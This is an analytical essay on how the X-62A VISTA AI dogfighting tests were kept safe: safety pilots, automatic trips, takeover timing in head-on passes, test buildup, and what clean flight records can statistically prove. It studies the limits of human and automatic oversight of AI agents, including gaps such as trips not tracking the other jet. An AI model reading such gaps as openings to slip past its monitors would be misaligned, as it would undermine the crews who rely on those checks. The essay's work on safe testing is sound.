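Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes the crew's work, based on a visit to Edwards just before the first AI flights. An experienced F-16 instructor pilot with extra training on VISTA sat in the back and could shut off the simulation and the agent at any moment. Only three people were qualified for that role at the time. The person in front needed only to pass a flight physical and was usually a flight engineer who ran the simulation system or, on the AI flights, someone who oversaw the agent.

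According to Calspan, VISTA's designers had moved the pilot-in-command's controls and displays to the rear so that visiting pilots could fly from the front without qualifying on the aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that the rear cockpit had repeater displays and automatic throttle tracking. The tracking presumably kept the rear throttle matched to the engine's power, so that thrust wouldn't jump if the rear pilot suddenly took over.

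Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense how a test point began. The pilot flew the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in front loaded the simulated aircraft, and the pilot engaged the simulation. The person in front then used a tablet to load an agent, and one of them pushed a button to hand over control. The team had prepared several flight patterns and chose between them in the air. Defense News reports that the team also learned to upload changed software to the jet, sometimes during a flight.

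Defense News describes both people on board during the dogfights as pilots. On the May 2024 flight, Secretary Kendall sat in the front seat and the safety pilot sat behind him, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

The Have Leash plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* puts the safety pilot in front and the engineer in the back. Descriptions of actual VISTA flights all put the safety pilot in the back, so the plan is probably wrong. The seat matters because a safety pilot has to see the other jet. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the X-62A to stay level with or below the lead aircraft at close range so that the pilot could keep the lead in view. In a head-on pass, the opponent is almost straight ahead, where the front seat and the person in it may block the view from the back.

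The team had only three qualified pilots, which limited how much it could fly. Breaking Defense dates the first AI flight to 9 December 2022 and quotes Terry Wilson, who managed AFRL's beyond-visual-range program, as saying there were roughly 14 sorties by 16 December. He attributed about eight to ACE and six to his own program, but AFRL's official total is 12. If the three pilots shared the flights evenly, each flew four or five times in just over a week.

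### What the pilot added to the monitors

Hobbs and colleagues count the safety pilot as one of three independent protections, along with the automatic monitor and the filter. They note that only the pilot is not deterministic, meaning that a pilot may not always respond the same way to the same situation.

Unlike the software, the pilot can also look out of the window and tell that the data is wrong if the other jet is not in the reported position.

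Hobbs and colleagues wanted every preflight briefing to cover the limits of the filter and the monitor, so that pilots would know which alarming maneuvers the software would probably stop by itself and wouldn't end test points needlessly. They also wanted two to four separate paths for the signal a pilot uses to take control.

After an automatic trip, a pilot has to "almost take a breath for a second" while the F-16's own controls steady the jet, Bill Gray told The Air Current. There is time for this when the jet is high and alone, but in a head-on pass the wait might take up all the time available.

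In the Have Leash plan, the safety pilot, the crew of the other aircraft and the test conductor on the ground, who watches the data from the jet, can each end a test. The safety pilot has the final say on flight safety. The ACE team has not published its version of these arrangements.

### Earlier safety pilots

Safety pilots backed up experimental controls for decades before machine learning. In the late 1950s, the Air Force modified a jet trainer, the NT-33A, to imitate other aircraft. Its rear-seat pilot had standard controls in case the computer failed or the simulation became too hard to fly, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed NT-33A*. Shafer explains in *In-Flight Simulation Studies at the NASA Dryden Flight Research Facility* that the rear pilot also set the characteristics of the simulated aircraft.

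In 1960 the NT-33A simulated the X-15 rocket plane's return to the atmosphere. Shafer writes that the pilot in front took control while the jet was weightless and flew by instruments, with no view outside. Shafer doesn't say so, but the safety pilot must have flown the jet into the weightless arc and kept a lookout. More than 60 years later, the X-62A's safety pilots did much the same when they set up a test point and handed over control.

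The combination of a safety pilot and automatic trips is also old. *System Description and Performance Data for the USAF/CAL Variable Stability T-33 Airplane* (Hall and Huber, 1970) describes automatic safety trips, a sound and light warning when the system shut off, and rear-cockpit controls for engaging and disengaging it. NASA's variable-stability F-100C had one seat, so nobody else could take over. Its engineers put safety trips on the pitch controls because a fault could have driven the whole horizontal tail to an extreme position.

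On most of these flights, a human pilot was also flying the simulated aircraft. Warwick reports that test pilots flew the F-22's control laws on VISTA in the 1990s. The pilot in front might have lost control of a jet that handled badly but would not knowingly have flown it into another aircraft, so the safety pilot mainly had to watch how the jet handled. When an AI agent was flying, the safety pilot also had to judge where the jet was going and whether the maneuver made sense.

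### Turning away from a head-on collision

The reported 1,200 miles per hour was most likely the closing speed of the two jets. At that speed, aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds. If each jet had been flying that fast, they would meet in less than 0.6 seconds. The calculations that follow are illustrations, because nobody has published the flight paths.

Suppose two jets are on a collision course and one of them makes a level turn to get out of the way. At load factor n, it accelerates sideways at

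a = g · √(n² − 1)

To move a distance d to the side, it needs √(2d/a) seconds, so the turn has to begin when the jets are at least this far apart:

distance = c · √(2d/a)

Here c is the closure. The table gives the result for d = 1,000 feet, the minimum separation Shield AI has published. In the third column both jets turn equally hard in opposite directions, so each has to move only 500 feet. The last column adds two seconds for one pilot to react and roll the jet into the turn.

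| Load factor | One jet turns | Both jets turn apart | One jet turns, plus two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g | 7,000 ft | 5,000 ft | 10,600 ft |
| 6.8 g | 5,300 ft | 3,800 ft | 8,900 ft |
| 9 g | 4,600 ft | 3,300 ft | 8,200 ft |

Turning at 9 g instead of 4 g more than doubles the sideways acceleration but shortens the distance by only a third, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration. A two-second delay uses up 3,520 feet at any load factor.

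Missing the other jet takes less room than staying 1,000 feet away from it. A jet already in a 4 g turn when it is 2,000 feet from the other moves about 80 feet to the side before they meet. That is probably enough for a near miss, since the X-62A is less than 49 feet long and an F-16's wings span about 33 feet. But if the pilot takes half a second to react and the jet takes another half second to roll, the jet has only 0.14 seconds to turn and moves about one foot to the side, so the pilot could not prevent a collision that first became apparent at 2,000 feet.

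The pilot would have to recognize the danger about two miles away. From there, an F-16 seen head-on looks about a third as wide as the full moon. An aircraft on a collision course also stays at the same point on the canopy and appears to grow slowly at first. Its apparent size increases by a fifth between six and five seconds before impact, and doubles between two seconds and one.

### Catching a wrong turn

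The crews would have planned each pass so that the jets missed each other. The danger was that an agent heading for a safe pass would turn toward the opponent.

Suppose the agent turns the wrong way at 4 g, and the safety pilot takes control after t seconds. The pilot needs r seconds to roll the other way and then turns back just as hard. The jet's sideways movement toward the opponent's path is

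drift = a·t² + a·t·r

The wrong turn and the turn back each contribute half of the first term. The second term is the distance the jet slides sideways during the roll. With a at 125 feet per second squared and r at one second, the pilot has this long to notice the mistake and disengage:

| Planned passing distance | To avoid reaching the opponent's path | To stay 1,000 ft away |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 3.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
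| 1,000 ft | 2.4 seconds | No time |
| 500 ft | 1.6 seconds | Already too close |

This is the worst case for timing, in which the jets meet just when the drift is greatest. If the agent turns the wrong way only two seconds before the merge, the X-62A drifts about 250 feet before the jets pass, so a wide planned pass protects the crews from late mistakes even if the safety pilot does nothing. The calculation also assumes that the opponent flies straight, and the safety pilot has less time if the F-16 is turning toward the X-62A.

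How useful the safety pilot is therefore depends on the planned passing distance. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 feet gives the pilot about one more second, without which a person might not be able to intervene at all.

### How quickly people take over

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published how long the X-62A's safety pilots took to disengage an agent. Evidence from other settings suggests that 2.4 to 3.5 seconds is close to the limit of what people can do.

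The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, allows 12.5 seconds to avoid another aircraft after it comes into view. Seeing and recognizing the aircraft takes 1.1 seconds, and realizing it is on a collision course takes another 5 seconds. The pilot then needs 4 seconds to decide which way to turn and 0.4 seconds to move the controls, and the aircraft takes 2 seconds to respond. Jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cover 22,000 feet, more than four miles, in those 12.5 seconds.

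A safety pilot already knows where the opponent is, and the training rules largely settle which way to turn, so the steps for recognizing the aircraft and choosing a direction can be left out. That cuts the total to 7.4 seconds, or 13,000 feet. A fighter also responds faster than the light aircraft many readers of the guidance fly. But the pilot must still recognize a collision course, which is the longest step and is harder when both aircraft are maneuvering.

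Self-driving car research has produced more measurements of how long people need to take back control from a machine. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of just under three seconds, with wide variation. A safety pilot could be faster than these drivers, because the pilot is watching and has trained for the job, while many of the drivers were busy with something else. But the X-62A's safety pilot could also be slower, because the drivers usually received a warning. The pilot may have had to notice the danger unaided, since the original trips apparently did not track the other jet.

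Watching for rare events also gets harder with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and tried to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

The X-62A's crews were probably less prone to this, because practice fights are short and the safety pilot had to fly the jet back to its starting position after each one, which broke up the time spent watching. Growing confidence may have been a bigger problem. Officials say that nobody had to use the switch during the dogfights, and a pilot who has watched many uneventful fights may be slower to suspect that something is wrong in the next one.

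### Which dangers a person could stop

A safety pilot is most useful against dangers that develop over several seconds. If an agent chases another jet from behind and closes 60 miles per hour too fast, the distance between them takes 11 seconds to shrink from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The pilot can notice the mistake, wait to see whether the agent corrects it, and still disengage in time. A jet drifting toward the edge of the test range gives the pilot even longer.

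The pilot can also stop an agent that breaks no limit but behaves strangely. Hobbs and colleagues let the safety pilot judge matters such as how long to stay in the turbulent air behind the other jet or out of sight of it. For Have Leash, they suggested that the jets close at less than 10 feet per second when they were 100 to 300 feet apart, so closing that distance would take at least 20 seconds. In a head-on pass, jets close the same 200 feet in about a tenth of a second.

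Some dangers to the jet, such as a sudden excessive load, develop too quickly for a person to react, and the pilot's job is then to recover the jet after the safety system trips.

The head-on pass is hard to make safe because it develops quickly and involves a second aircraft. Safety depended largely on decisions made before the jets met. The agent had to have learned to pass at a safe distance, and the opposing pilot had to follow the same rules and be ready to break off. Under the training rules' 9,000-foot limit, an attacker at this closure rate must abandon a head-on gunshot five seconds before the merge, which leaves a person time to react if the other aircraft doesn't turn away.

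The opposing pilot was a second safeguard, but not a fully independent one. To the F-16 pilot, an agent's sudden turn and a safety pilot's takeover may look the same, and the pilots have no time to agree by radio which way each will turn. The training rule about steering to the right therefore also matters after a takeover, because it gives the F-16 pilot some idea of what the safety pilot will do.

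### What a crew on board ruled out

The crew's physical limits restricted what the team could let the agent do. Hobbs and colleagues required the filter to keep its own maneuvers within what the pilot could withstand. If the aircraft would eventually fly without a crew, this requirement applied only during the flight test. Trained pilots can withstand 9 g for short periods with special suits and breathing techniques. An agent flying an uncrewed aircraft built for such turns could sustain 9 g or more for as long as the aircraft had enough speed.

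High g-loads are harder on a safety pilot than on the person flying, because the safety pilot may not know that the agent is about to pull and so may not tense up first. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* mentions loss of consciousness and disorientation as reasons ground collisions are such a danger for military jets. Hobbs and colleagues add that an agent can stay within all its limits and still wear the pilot down, so they wanted pilots who suspected they were impaired to end the test early.

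A blackout would be especially dangerous with this design because the safety pilot takes control when the monitor trips. If an agent pulled hard enough to trip it, the pilot might be losing consciousness at that moment. Pilots typically need 20 seconds or more to recover from a blackout, and a jet in a 45-degree dive at 600 miles per hour loses more than 12,000 feet in that time. The F-16's normal controls would steady the jet, but the published descriptions do not show that they would pull it out of the dive. This is a reason to set the load limit well below what a pilot can survive.

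Having a crew on board also rules out experiments whose failure would be fatal. The team could not switch off the trips near the ground to see whether an agent would respect the limits on its own, or fly an agent that it expected to misjudge head-on passes. It could run these experiments with a simulated opponent or a floor that existed only in software, but then a mistake would not show what happens in a real emergency.

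Taking the crew out of the X-62A would have removed only part of this restriction. The opposing F-16 would still have had a pilot, and the X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force would not want to lose it. A remote pilot would also have relied on a data link and a display, and could not have felt the jet begin to fly abnormally. Cotting told Breaking Defense that having a pilot on board reduced the risk enough for the team to test more often.

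The Air Force kept a safety pilot on board as the agents improved. One was still there in the tests reported in 2026, when an agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* attributes this partly to Air Force protocol and partly to the need for someone who could take manual control.

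In July 2026, DARPA described its tests of other converted F-16s as "human-on-the-loop", which generally means that a person supervises the machine and can step in, but does not approve each action. The pilot of these jets changes between human and AI control by flipping a switch. DARPA's announcement does not mention automatic trips like those on the X-62A. If the converted jets have none, their pilots will have to catch even the fastest failures themselves.

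## The buildup from simulated opponents to head-on passes

In a head-on pass, a safety pilot has a few seconds at most to correct an agent's mistake, so the ACE team left those passes until last. In this method, which flight testers call buildup, a team orders its test points (the individual maneuvers it wants to fly) from least to most risky. It decides beforehand what result will allow it to move on, and if something surprising happens, it stops and returns to a point it understands.

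Under the Air Force Test Center's instruction, teams must define how a test will approach a dangerous or unknown condition and write down the criteria for continuing and especially for stopping. If nobody can reliably predict what will happen, the steps toward that condition may have to be smaller. That probably applied to the ACE agents, because the only predictions came from the simulators where they had learned to fly.

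The Air Force Test Center also makes it easier to slow a buildup down than to speed it up. A squadron commander can approve an extra precautionary step as a minor change. A team needs a safety review and an amendment to its safety plan to reorder test cards in a way that breaks the planned buildup.

Test teams need to choose the order of a buildup carefully, because the smallest control movement is not always the safest place to start. Allan Jespersen, a test pilot school instructor writing in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2021), gives the example of a full roll in the T-6B, a propeller-driven trainer. With a small stick movement, the aircraft rolls so slowly that its nose drops while it is upside down. It finishes in a steep dive, so a larger movement is safer at first. Jespersen advises teams to consider how hard each test point is to fly and what attitude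 it leaves the aircraft in, and to revisit the order as they learn.

A dogfight raises the same difficulty. An agent that is being chased has to turn as hard as it can, so a defensive start may carry the highest risk of damaging the jet even if it carries the lowest risk of collision. Officials said the team began with defensive flying. That order makes sense if the team ranked test points by collision risk and relied on the safety trips to protect the structure, though this explanation is an inference.

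### Simulation and the pass marks

Colonel Valpiani told reporters that the team moved to live flight only when simulations showed that the agents were "routinely" safe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine calls this approach "crawl-walk-run". Officials have not published a figure for how often the agents had to be safe to meet that standard.

Shield AI has published marks of more than 90 percent kills in offensive matches and fewer than 10 percent deaths in defensive ones. A kill means a simulated gunshot that would have destroyed the other jet. The company also scored how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed. To prepare for these tests, its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly strong opponents.

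The kill and death rates mostly measure winning. An agent could kill 95 percent of its targets by closing to 400 feet each time, well inside the 1,000-foot separation limit. The death rate is not a much better measure of safety, since a pilot can lose a practice fight without anyone being in danger. If Shield AI also counts flying into the ground as a death, a 10 percent allowance would be far too high for a jet with people on board. The company's separate goal of near-zero safety violations matters more for the crew, but it had no numerical threshold.

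The team still had reason to require an agent to fight well. A weak one would waste flights and might lose before the fight reached the conditions the team wanted to examine.

Shield AI does not identify the opponents used for these marks, and a 90 percent win rate against weak ones would mean little. The company also gives no mark for head-on starts, in which neither side has the advantage. Flight tests could not have checked the percentages closely, because an agent with a true win rate of only 75 percent in offensive fights would still win its first five about one time in four.

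### Real hardware on the ground

After an agent passes its tests in simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing runs it on the aircraft's own equipment on the ground. The agent's computer exchanges messages with the real hardware, while a simulator supplies the motion of the jet and its opponent.

This stage can expose faults unrelated to tactics, such as a number in the wrong units or a message that arrives late. A delay matters more when the jets are closing faster. If the agent is closing from behind at 60 miles per hour and its information about its opponent is a tenth of a second old, the other jet is about 9 feet nearer than the data indicates. If the jets are closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour, the error is 176 feet. A team could fly many gentle chases without noticing a delay that would matter in a head-on pass.

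Search, an Air Force test pilot, describes the same progression for ACE as a whole, with months of planning and coordination among dozens of organizations before live flight. Every team had to use the same fixed inputs, commands, tasks and training methods. Search considers this a drawback because teams had to give up exploring other algorithms to meet the schedule. A fixed interface also has a safety benefit that he does not discuss. Once engineers have tested the connection between agent and aircraft, much of that work remains valid for the next agent that uses it.

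### Real flight, imaginary opponents

The ACE agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022 against "constructive" opponents, the military's term for opponents that exist only in software. AFRL says the agents dogfought AI "red-team" agents of this kind. The weapons were also simulated, according to DARPA.

Against a simulated opponent, the jet could still hit the ground, overload its wings or lose control, but it could not collide with the other aircraft. The team could therefore have flown head-on passes from the first day and measured how close the agent came. An agent that passed 300 feet from a simulated jet would have broken the separation limit without hurting anyone. Officials have not said whether the team used such measurements to decide when an agent was ready for a real opponent.

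A simulated opponent also prepares the crew imperfectly for a real one. Its exact position is known, so the tests don't include the measuring and transmitting needed to locate a real jet. It flies as programmed, and a human pilot may do something the programmers did not think of. The safety pilot cannot see it through the canopy, so the crew gets little practice at judging whether a real pass looks wrong.

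Hefron reported no major problems in December but noted some differences from the simulated results, which he considered normal. He did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came close to the Test Center's standard for halting a test. The April 2023 flights are even harder to place in the sequence because nobody has said what the agents flew against.

### From defense to head-on

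In September 2023 a human pilot in an F-16 replaced the simulated opponent. The sources agree that the X-62A flew defensively first, but differ on what came next. Kohler describes a switch to "offensive high-aspect nose-to-nose engagements", which suggests a single further step, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says the jet moved to offense gradually. Chases from behind would be a natural step between defensive flying and nose-to-nose passes. Shield AI says its agent flew offensive maneuvers against a crewed F-16, but does not say this happened in September.

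Officials gave this order with little explanation beyond building confidence in flight safety. The reasoning that follows is an inference from the geometry.

Suppose the attacker keeps its nose pointed at its target. The general closure formula then reduces to

closure = V_A − V_T cos(aspect)

where V_A is the attacker's speed and V_T is the target's. With both jets at 600 miles per hour, the results are:

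| Aspect | Closure | Time to close 1,000 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (directly behind) | 0 mph | Does not close |
| 30° | 80 mph | 8.5 seconds |
| 60° | 300 mph | 2.3 seconds |
| 90° | 600 mph | 1.1 seconds |
| 180° (nose to nose) | 1,200 mph | 0.6 seconds |

In defensive set-ups, the F-16 starts behind the X-62A, and its human pilot controls most of the closure. The agent has to turn hard enough to spoil the other pilot's aim without overloading the jet, running out of airspeed or descending through the altitude floor. The turn increases the aspect, so the F-16 will close rapidly if its pilot keeps pointing straight at the X-62A. But a trained pilot expects this and can slow down or aim behind it. The main collision risk is that the agent turns or slows suddenly and the pilot reacts too late. Defense News reports that some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, which probably refers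 to these starts.

This is a good first step because a human pilot with the other jet in view is responsible for avoiding a collision. The agent's worst mistakes would mostly endanger its own aircraft, and the trips were designed for those mistakes.

Even when the agent starts on defense, it may end up behind the F-16 and begin to attack if the F-16 overshoots. To keep the steps separate, the crews would have had to end the fight when the roles changed.

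In offensive set-ups, the X-62A starts behind the target, and the agent controls how fast it closes in. The agent has to point the nose at the target and get close enough to shoot, but start slowing down early enough to stay outside the minimum separation. The collision risk now comes mostly from the agent's judgment. Pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive in these set-ups and suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target.

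The F-16 pilot can make the agent's task harder by turning or slowing, and the test safer by flying predictably. A cautious team could start with the F-16 flying straight, then let it turn gently, and only later let its pilot fight back. Officials have not said whether the ACE team did this.

In a high-aspect set-up, where the jets pass nose to nose, both aircraft contribute to the closing speed and neither can reduce it much. A jet that slows at half a g for six seconds takes only about 5 percent off a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, so the agent has to control where it passes. It must choose a side that agrees with the other pilot's choice, keep to it until the jets have passed, and only then turn to fight. An error by either aircraft can cause a collision.

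The crews can plan the spacing of the first head-on pass, but the spacing of the next one depends on how the agent and the human fly in between. If both jets turn toward the same side of the sky at 5 g and 600 miles per hour, they fly around the same circle in opposite directions and meet nose to nose again after about 17 seconds. A team could build up by stopping the first head-on fights immediately after the jets pass and letting later ones continue. Nobody has said how long the September fights lasted.

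Defense News also reports that the tests included vertical maneuvering, in which a jet climbs or dives to gain an advantage. A jet that starts at 600 miles per hour and climbs 6,000 feet with thrust equal to drag slows to about 425 miles per hour. At that speed its wing can produce only about half as much lift, so it cannot turn as hard to avoid the other aircraft. It then has to descend toward the altitude floor. Vertical fights therefore combine the risks of collision, low speed and ground impact, which a buildup ordinarily tries to introduce separately.

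Valpiani said the school's student test pilots and engineers had a major hand in designing the tests. The school has not published the test cards, which would show the intermediate steps and the conditions for moving between them.

### Does yesterday's agent count?

Buildup relies on the thing under test staying much the same from one step to the next. An aircraft's wing doesn't change between flights, so a safe flight at 500 miles per hour is useful evidence about a flight at 550. But The War Zone reported that the team reprogrammed the ACE agents almost daily, and Shield AI says its engineers refined its agents between flights instead of waiting for formal test events.

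Some of these changes may have been ordinary code fixes, whose effects engineers can often trace. Retraining is harder to assess because it can adjust weights throughout the network and alter behavior that engineers did not mean to change. For example, training an agent to approach more gently for a gunshot might also change which side it passes an oncoming jet on.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much evidence retraining can cost. If an agent completes n passes without breaking a limit, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is

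p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 clean passes, p is about 26 percent, and after 100 it is about 3 percent. If ten versions of an agent each fly 10 of those 100 passes, the 3 percent figure holds only if the versions behave alike. Without that assumption, p is about 26 percent for each version. The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent and equally difficult, which real test points are not.

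The X-62A also carried agents from several teams, so a safe defensive flight by one company's agent is weak evidence of how another company's agent would approach the F-16.

Some evidence from earlier flights still applies after the agent is retrained, because those flights also test the aircraft, data link, radio procedures and crews, none of which depend on the agent's weights. For example, a pilot who has flown several defensive fights against the X-62A knows how it looks when it turns hard and how the test conductor calls a stop.

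The best reply to the objection is that the team relied for safety on the unchanged safety trips that Bill Gray described to The Air Current, never on the agent. Kohler writes that a lack of independent control was one reason machine learning had historically stayed out of flight. Bowers and Thomas held the XQ-58A to the standard that such protections must work whatever the agent does. If the X-62A's trips meet that standard, a new version of the agent does not weaken them.

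This reply is convincing for hazards within a single aircraft, because a load limit trips at the same g however recently the network was trained.

The reply is much weaker for a midair collision, because the original trips apparently did not track the other jet. The team therefore had good reason to want evidence about the exact version of the agent that would fly a head-on pass. But the head-on passes came at the end of the campaign, when there had been the most opportunities to retrain the agent.

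Engineers can deal with this by freezing the agent before the riskiest flights, so that the version that completed the offensive set-ups also flies the head-on ones. They can also use regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has stopped working. No public account shows whether the ACE team froze its agents or repeated easier test points in the air.

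Repeating every earlier test in flight would be expensive. The X-62A's intercept tests in 2026 averaged only about three and a half intercepts per flight, although an intercept probably takes longer to set up than a close-range fight. Simulation is far cheaper. A company that runs millions of simulated fights a day can put a new agent through every earlier scenario overnight. This would catch a version that no longer kept to the separation limit, but would miss errors that appear only in the air.

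The Air Force has not published a rule that clearly settles the matter. The Test Center's instruction does not mention regression testing or retrained software. A retrained agent that flies the same test points might not trigger a new safety review, since the test conditions, known hazards and risk level could stay the same. The instruction leaves it to local rules to define a major change to the test plan, and the ACE safety plan may have included its own requirements.

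Shield AI comes closest to describing how refined agents were cleared to fly. It says an agent flies only after passing simulation and hardware testing, but does not say whether each refined version had to repeat both. If refined versions could skip these tests, some may have flown with much less test evidence than the original.

### More dogfights, then missiles and a live sensor

After September 2023, Hefron planned more fights against F-16s to refine the agents and try different scenarios. Secretary Kendall's flight in May 2024 was part of that continued testing. Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) says the jet's autonomous maneuvers on that flight were on par with those of an experienced F-16 pilot. It gives no score or comparison, so the claim is better read as an impression than as a result.

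In the next published project, Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School trained an agent to evade missiles rather than to dogfight, according to The Aviationist (2026), which drew on a company press release. Students defined the scenario and helped shape the agent's training, which used billions of simulated missions. They tested the agent in a detailed F-16 simulator, then flew more than 100 test points with it. The 2025 flight on which an agent's unexpected push lifted its crew out of their seats was probably part of this project, though the release does not mention it.

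The threat was presumably simulated, since testers would not fire live missiles at a crewed jet. Have Remy's collision risk was therefore closer to that of the December 2022 flights than to that of the dogfights. Starting again with a simulated opponent is reasonable when an agent has a new task, even if the aircraft has already flown harder tests with other agents.

Have Remy also tested a partial solution to the retraining problem. Students gave feedback on algorithms that monitored how closely an agent's behavior in flight matched its behavior in simulation. A team has more reason to trust simulated tests of the next version if the match is consistently close, and it can stop and go back a step if the match suddenly gets worse. Lockheed Martin says the project demonstrated a robust transfer from simulation to flight, and that engineers could test updates within hours. It has not published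 how closely behavior in flight matched the simulation, how often they differed, or what difference would have halted a test.

In April 2026 the school also tested an agent with real sensor data, in a project called HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet, and the agent used the sensor's data to steer into position for an attack. Earlier X-62A agents had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Search estimates that the ACE agents directly received fewer than 100 numbers about their opponent, while real sensors might produce megabits every second.

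Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that the jet completed 27 of these intercepts in eight flights. The company calls them successful but does not say how many the agent attempted.

An intercept generally has simpler geometry than a dogfight, since it ends when the aircraft reaches a good position rather than continuing through repeated turns. HAVE HEAT may therefore have followed a step-by-step buildup by making the data harder to work with while keeping the flying easier. This is an inference, because neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has published the T-38's maneuvers or the minimum distance between the jets.

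The infrared sensor adds another hazard because it detects heat without sending out a signal, so it measures direction well but cannot measure distance directly. A jet two miles away closing at 300 miles per hour and one four miles away closing at 600 would both arrive in 24 seconds, and both could stay in exactly the same direction throughout. Software can estimate the distance, for example from how the target's direction changes when the X-62A turns, but a wrong estimate would also give the agent the wrong closing speed.

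A safety monitor that used the same estimate could make the same mistake. The T-38 could have transmitted its own position to the X-62A as a check, but no public account says whether it did. The PhantomStrike radar that the Air Force plans to add to the X-62A would measure distance directly.

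## How the limits shaped what the AI was tested on

The public safety record of the September 2023 dogfights rests on two claims. Kohler writes that the test pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by The War Zone, says the campaign had no violations of the training rules. These claims don't establish whether the X-62A's automatic trips fired, and no official appears to have said publicly that they never did.

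### Three different claims

The safety switch is manual, while a trip can disengage an agent automatically. Suppose an agent is 3,000 feet from the F-16 and 15,000 feet up when it pulls too hard and reaches the load limit. The monitor disconnects it, the jet steadies itself, and the safety pilot flies back to the starting position. Nobody has used the switch. The jets also stayed within the training rules, because they were high, far apart and still below the 9 g that an ordinary F-16 can stand. Both official claims would therefore be true even though the agent could not finish the fight safely.

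A fight can also end by radio. The F-16 pilot might call "knock it off" because the X-62A is turning the wrong way, before the agent has broken any rule. The safety pilot would then routinely disengage the agent. Officials have not said whether they would count that as using the switch, and they have not published the number of such calls.

Defense News comes closest to reporting that the trips never fired. According to its article, the pilots on board "never had to take over flying", which implies no trips, since a trip always ends with a pilot flying. But this is a reporter's paraphrase, and pilots did fly part of each mission to set up the test points before handing over to the agent. The phrase probably means that no emergency forced a pilot to take over.

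The U.S. Air Force was similarly loose in describing Secretary Kendall's May 2024 flight, writing that neither he nor his safety pilot touched the X-62A's controls at any time. If the crew followed the usual procedure, the safety pilot flew the jet to its starting height and speed, so the statement can only be true of the periods when an agent was engaged.

In the X-62A's 2025 missile-evasion tests, crews took back the controls whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters, which implies that this happened at least once. Those agents had a different task, so the tests are weak evidence of how often the dogfighting agents exceeded their limits, but they are a reason not to assume it never happened.

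The claims also cover different periods. Kohler's claim is about the dogfights over Edwards, probably the September flights against a crewed F-16. The speaker in the video refers to the "test campaign", which could also include the flights of December 2022 and April 2023.

### The missing scores

Hefron and Valpiani declined to tell reporters how many times the X-62A beat the F-16. One possible reason is a U.S. Air Force rule that treats training results as unclassified but controlled when they reveal what a weapon system can or cannot do in combat. Air Combat Command decides whether outsiders may see those results. Neither officer cited the rule, and ACE was a test program, so the rule may not have been the reason.

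No public source gives the number of dogfights either. The closest figure is from Kendall's flight eight months later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him saying that three versions of the agent flew in about 10 to 12 situations against an F-16 pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that it was "roughly an even fight".

Twelve fights are too few to measure the agents' skill well. If the agents won six, their true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 percent. If the three versions shared the fights equally, each flew about four. Kendall was also describing his impression as a passenger, and he had just made a public show of confidence in the program.

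Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng gave The War Zone a far higher figure in April 2024, saying the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of its engagements. At that rate, the agent would have about a 1 percent chance of losing at least one of twelve fights, which is hard to reconcile with an even fight if Shield AI's agent was among those Kendall saw. Tseng did not name the opponents, and the figure most likely comes from simulation.

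### What a run of clean flights can prove

Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights passed without an intervention of any kind, and that they were independent and alike. The formula that bounded the failure rate after a run of clean passes then gives the highest intervention rate consistent with the record, at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

A clean record would therefore be surprising only if the agents needed rescuing on more than about 13 percent of flights. An agent that needed rescuing on one flight in 20 would still have a 34 percent chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue.

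The bound depends heavily on how many flights count:

| Clean flights | Highest intervention rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kohler's claim covers only the dogfights. If the 21 flights include all 12 from December 2022, at most nine took place in September 2023, and the figure for the dogfights alone would be 28 percent or higher.

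Counting fights instead of flights makes the result look better. With ten fights per flight, 210 clean fights would put the bound at 1.4 percent. But the fights on one flight share a crew, an opposing pilot and probably only a few versions of the agent, so an agent's tendency to turn the wrong way may show up in all ten or in none.

The calculation also assumes that the same agent flew every time. The team reprogrammed its agents almost daily, so some versions may have only one clean flight, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. Flights by earlier versions are still evidence about later ones if the versions behaved alike, but outsiders can't judge how alike they were.

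The flights also varied in difficulty, as they must in a buildup. The December 2022 flights were against software opponents, so they could not have produced a last-second takeover to avoid a collision. The 13 percent figure still holds as an average over all 21 flights, but the rate on the hardest flights could be much higher. Suppose 17 flights were easy enough that no agent would ever need a takeover, and the other four, with head-on passes, each had a 50 percent chance of needing one. The chance of completing all 21 flights without a takeover would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. So the record is just barely compatible with agents that would need a takeover on half of the hardest flights.

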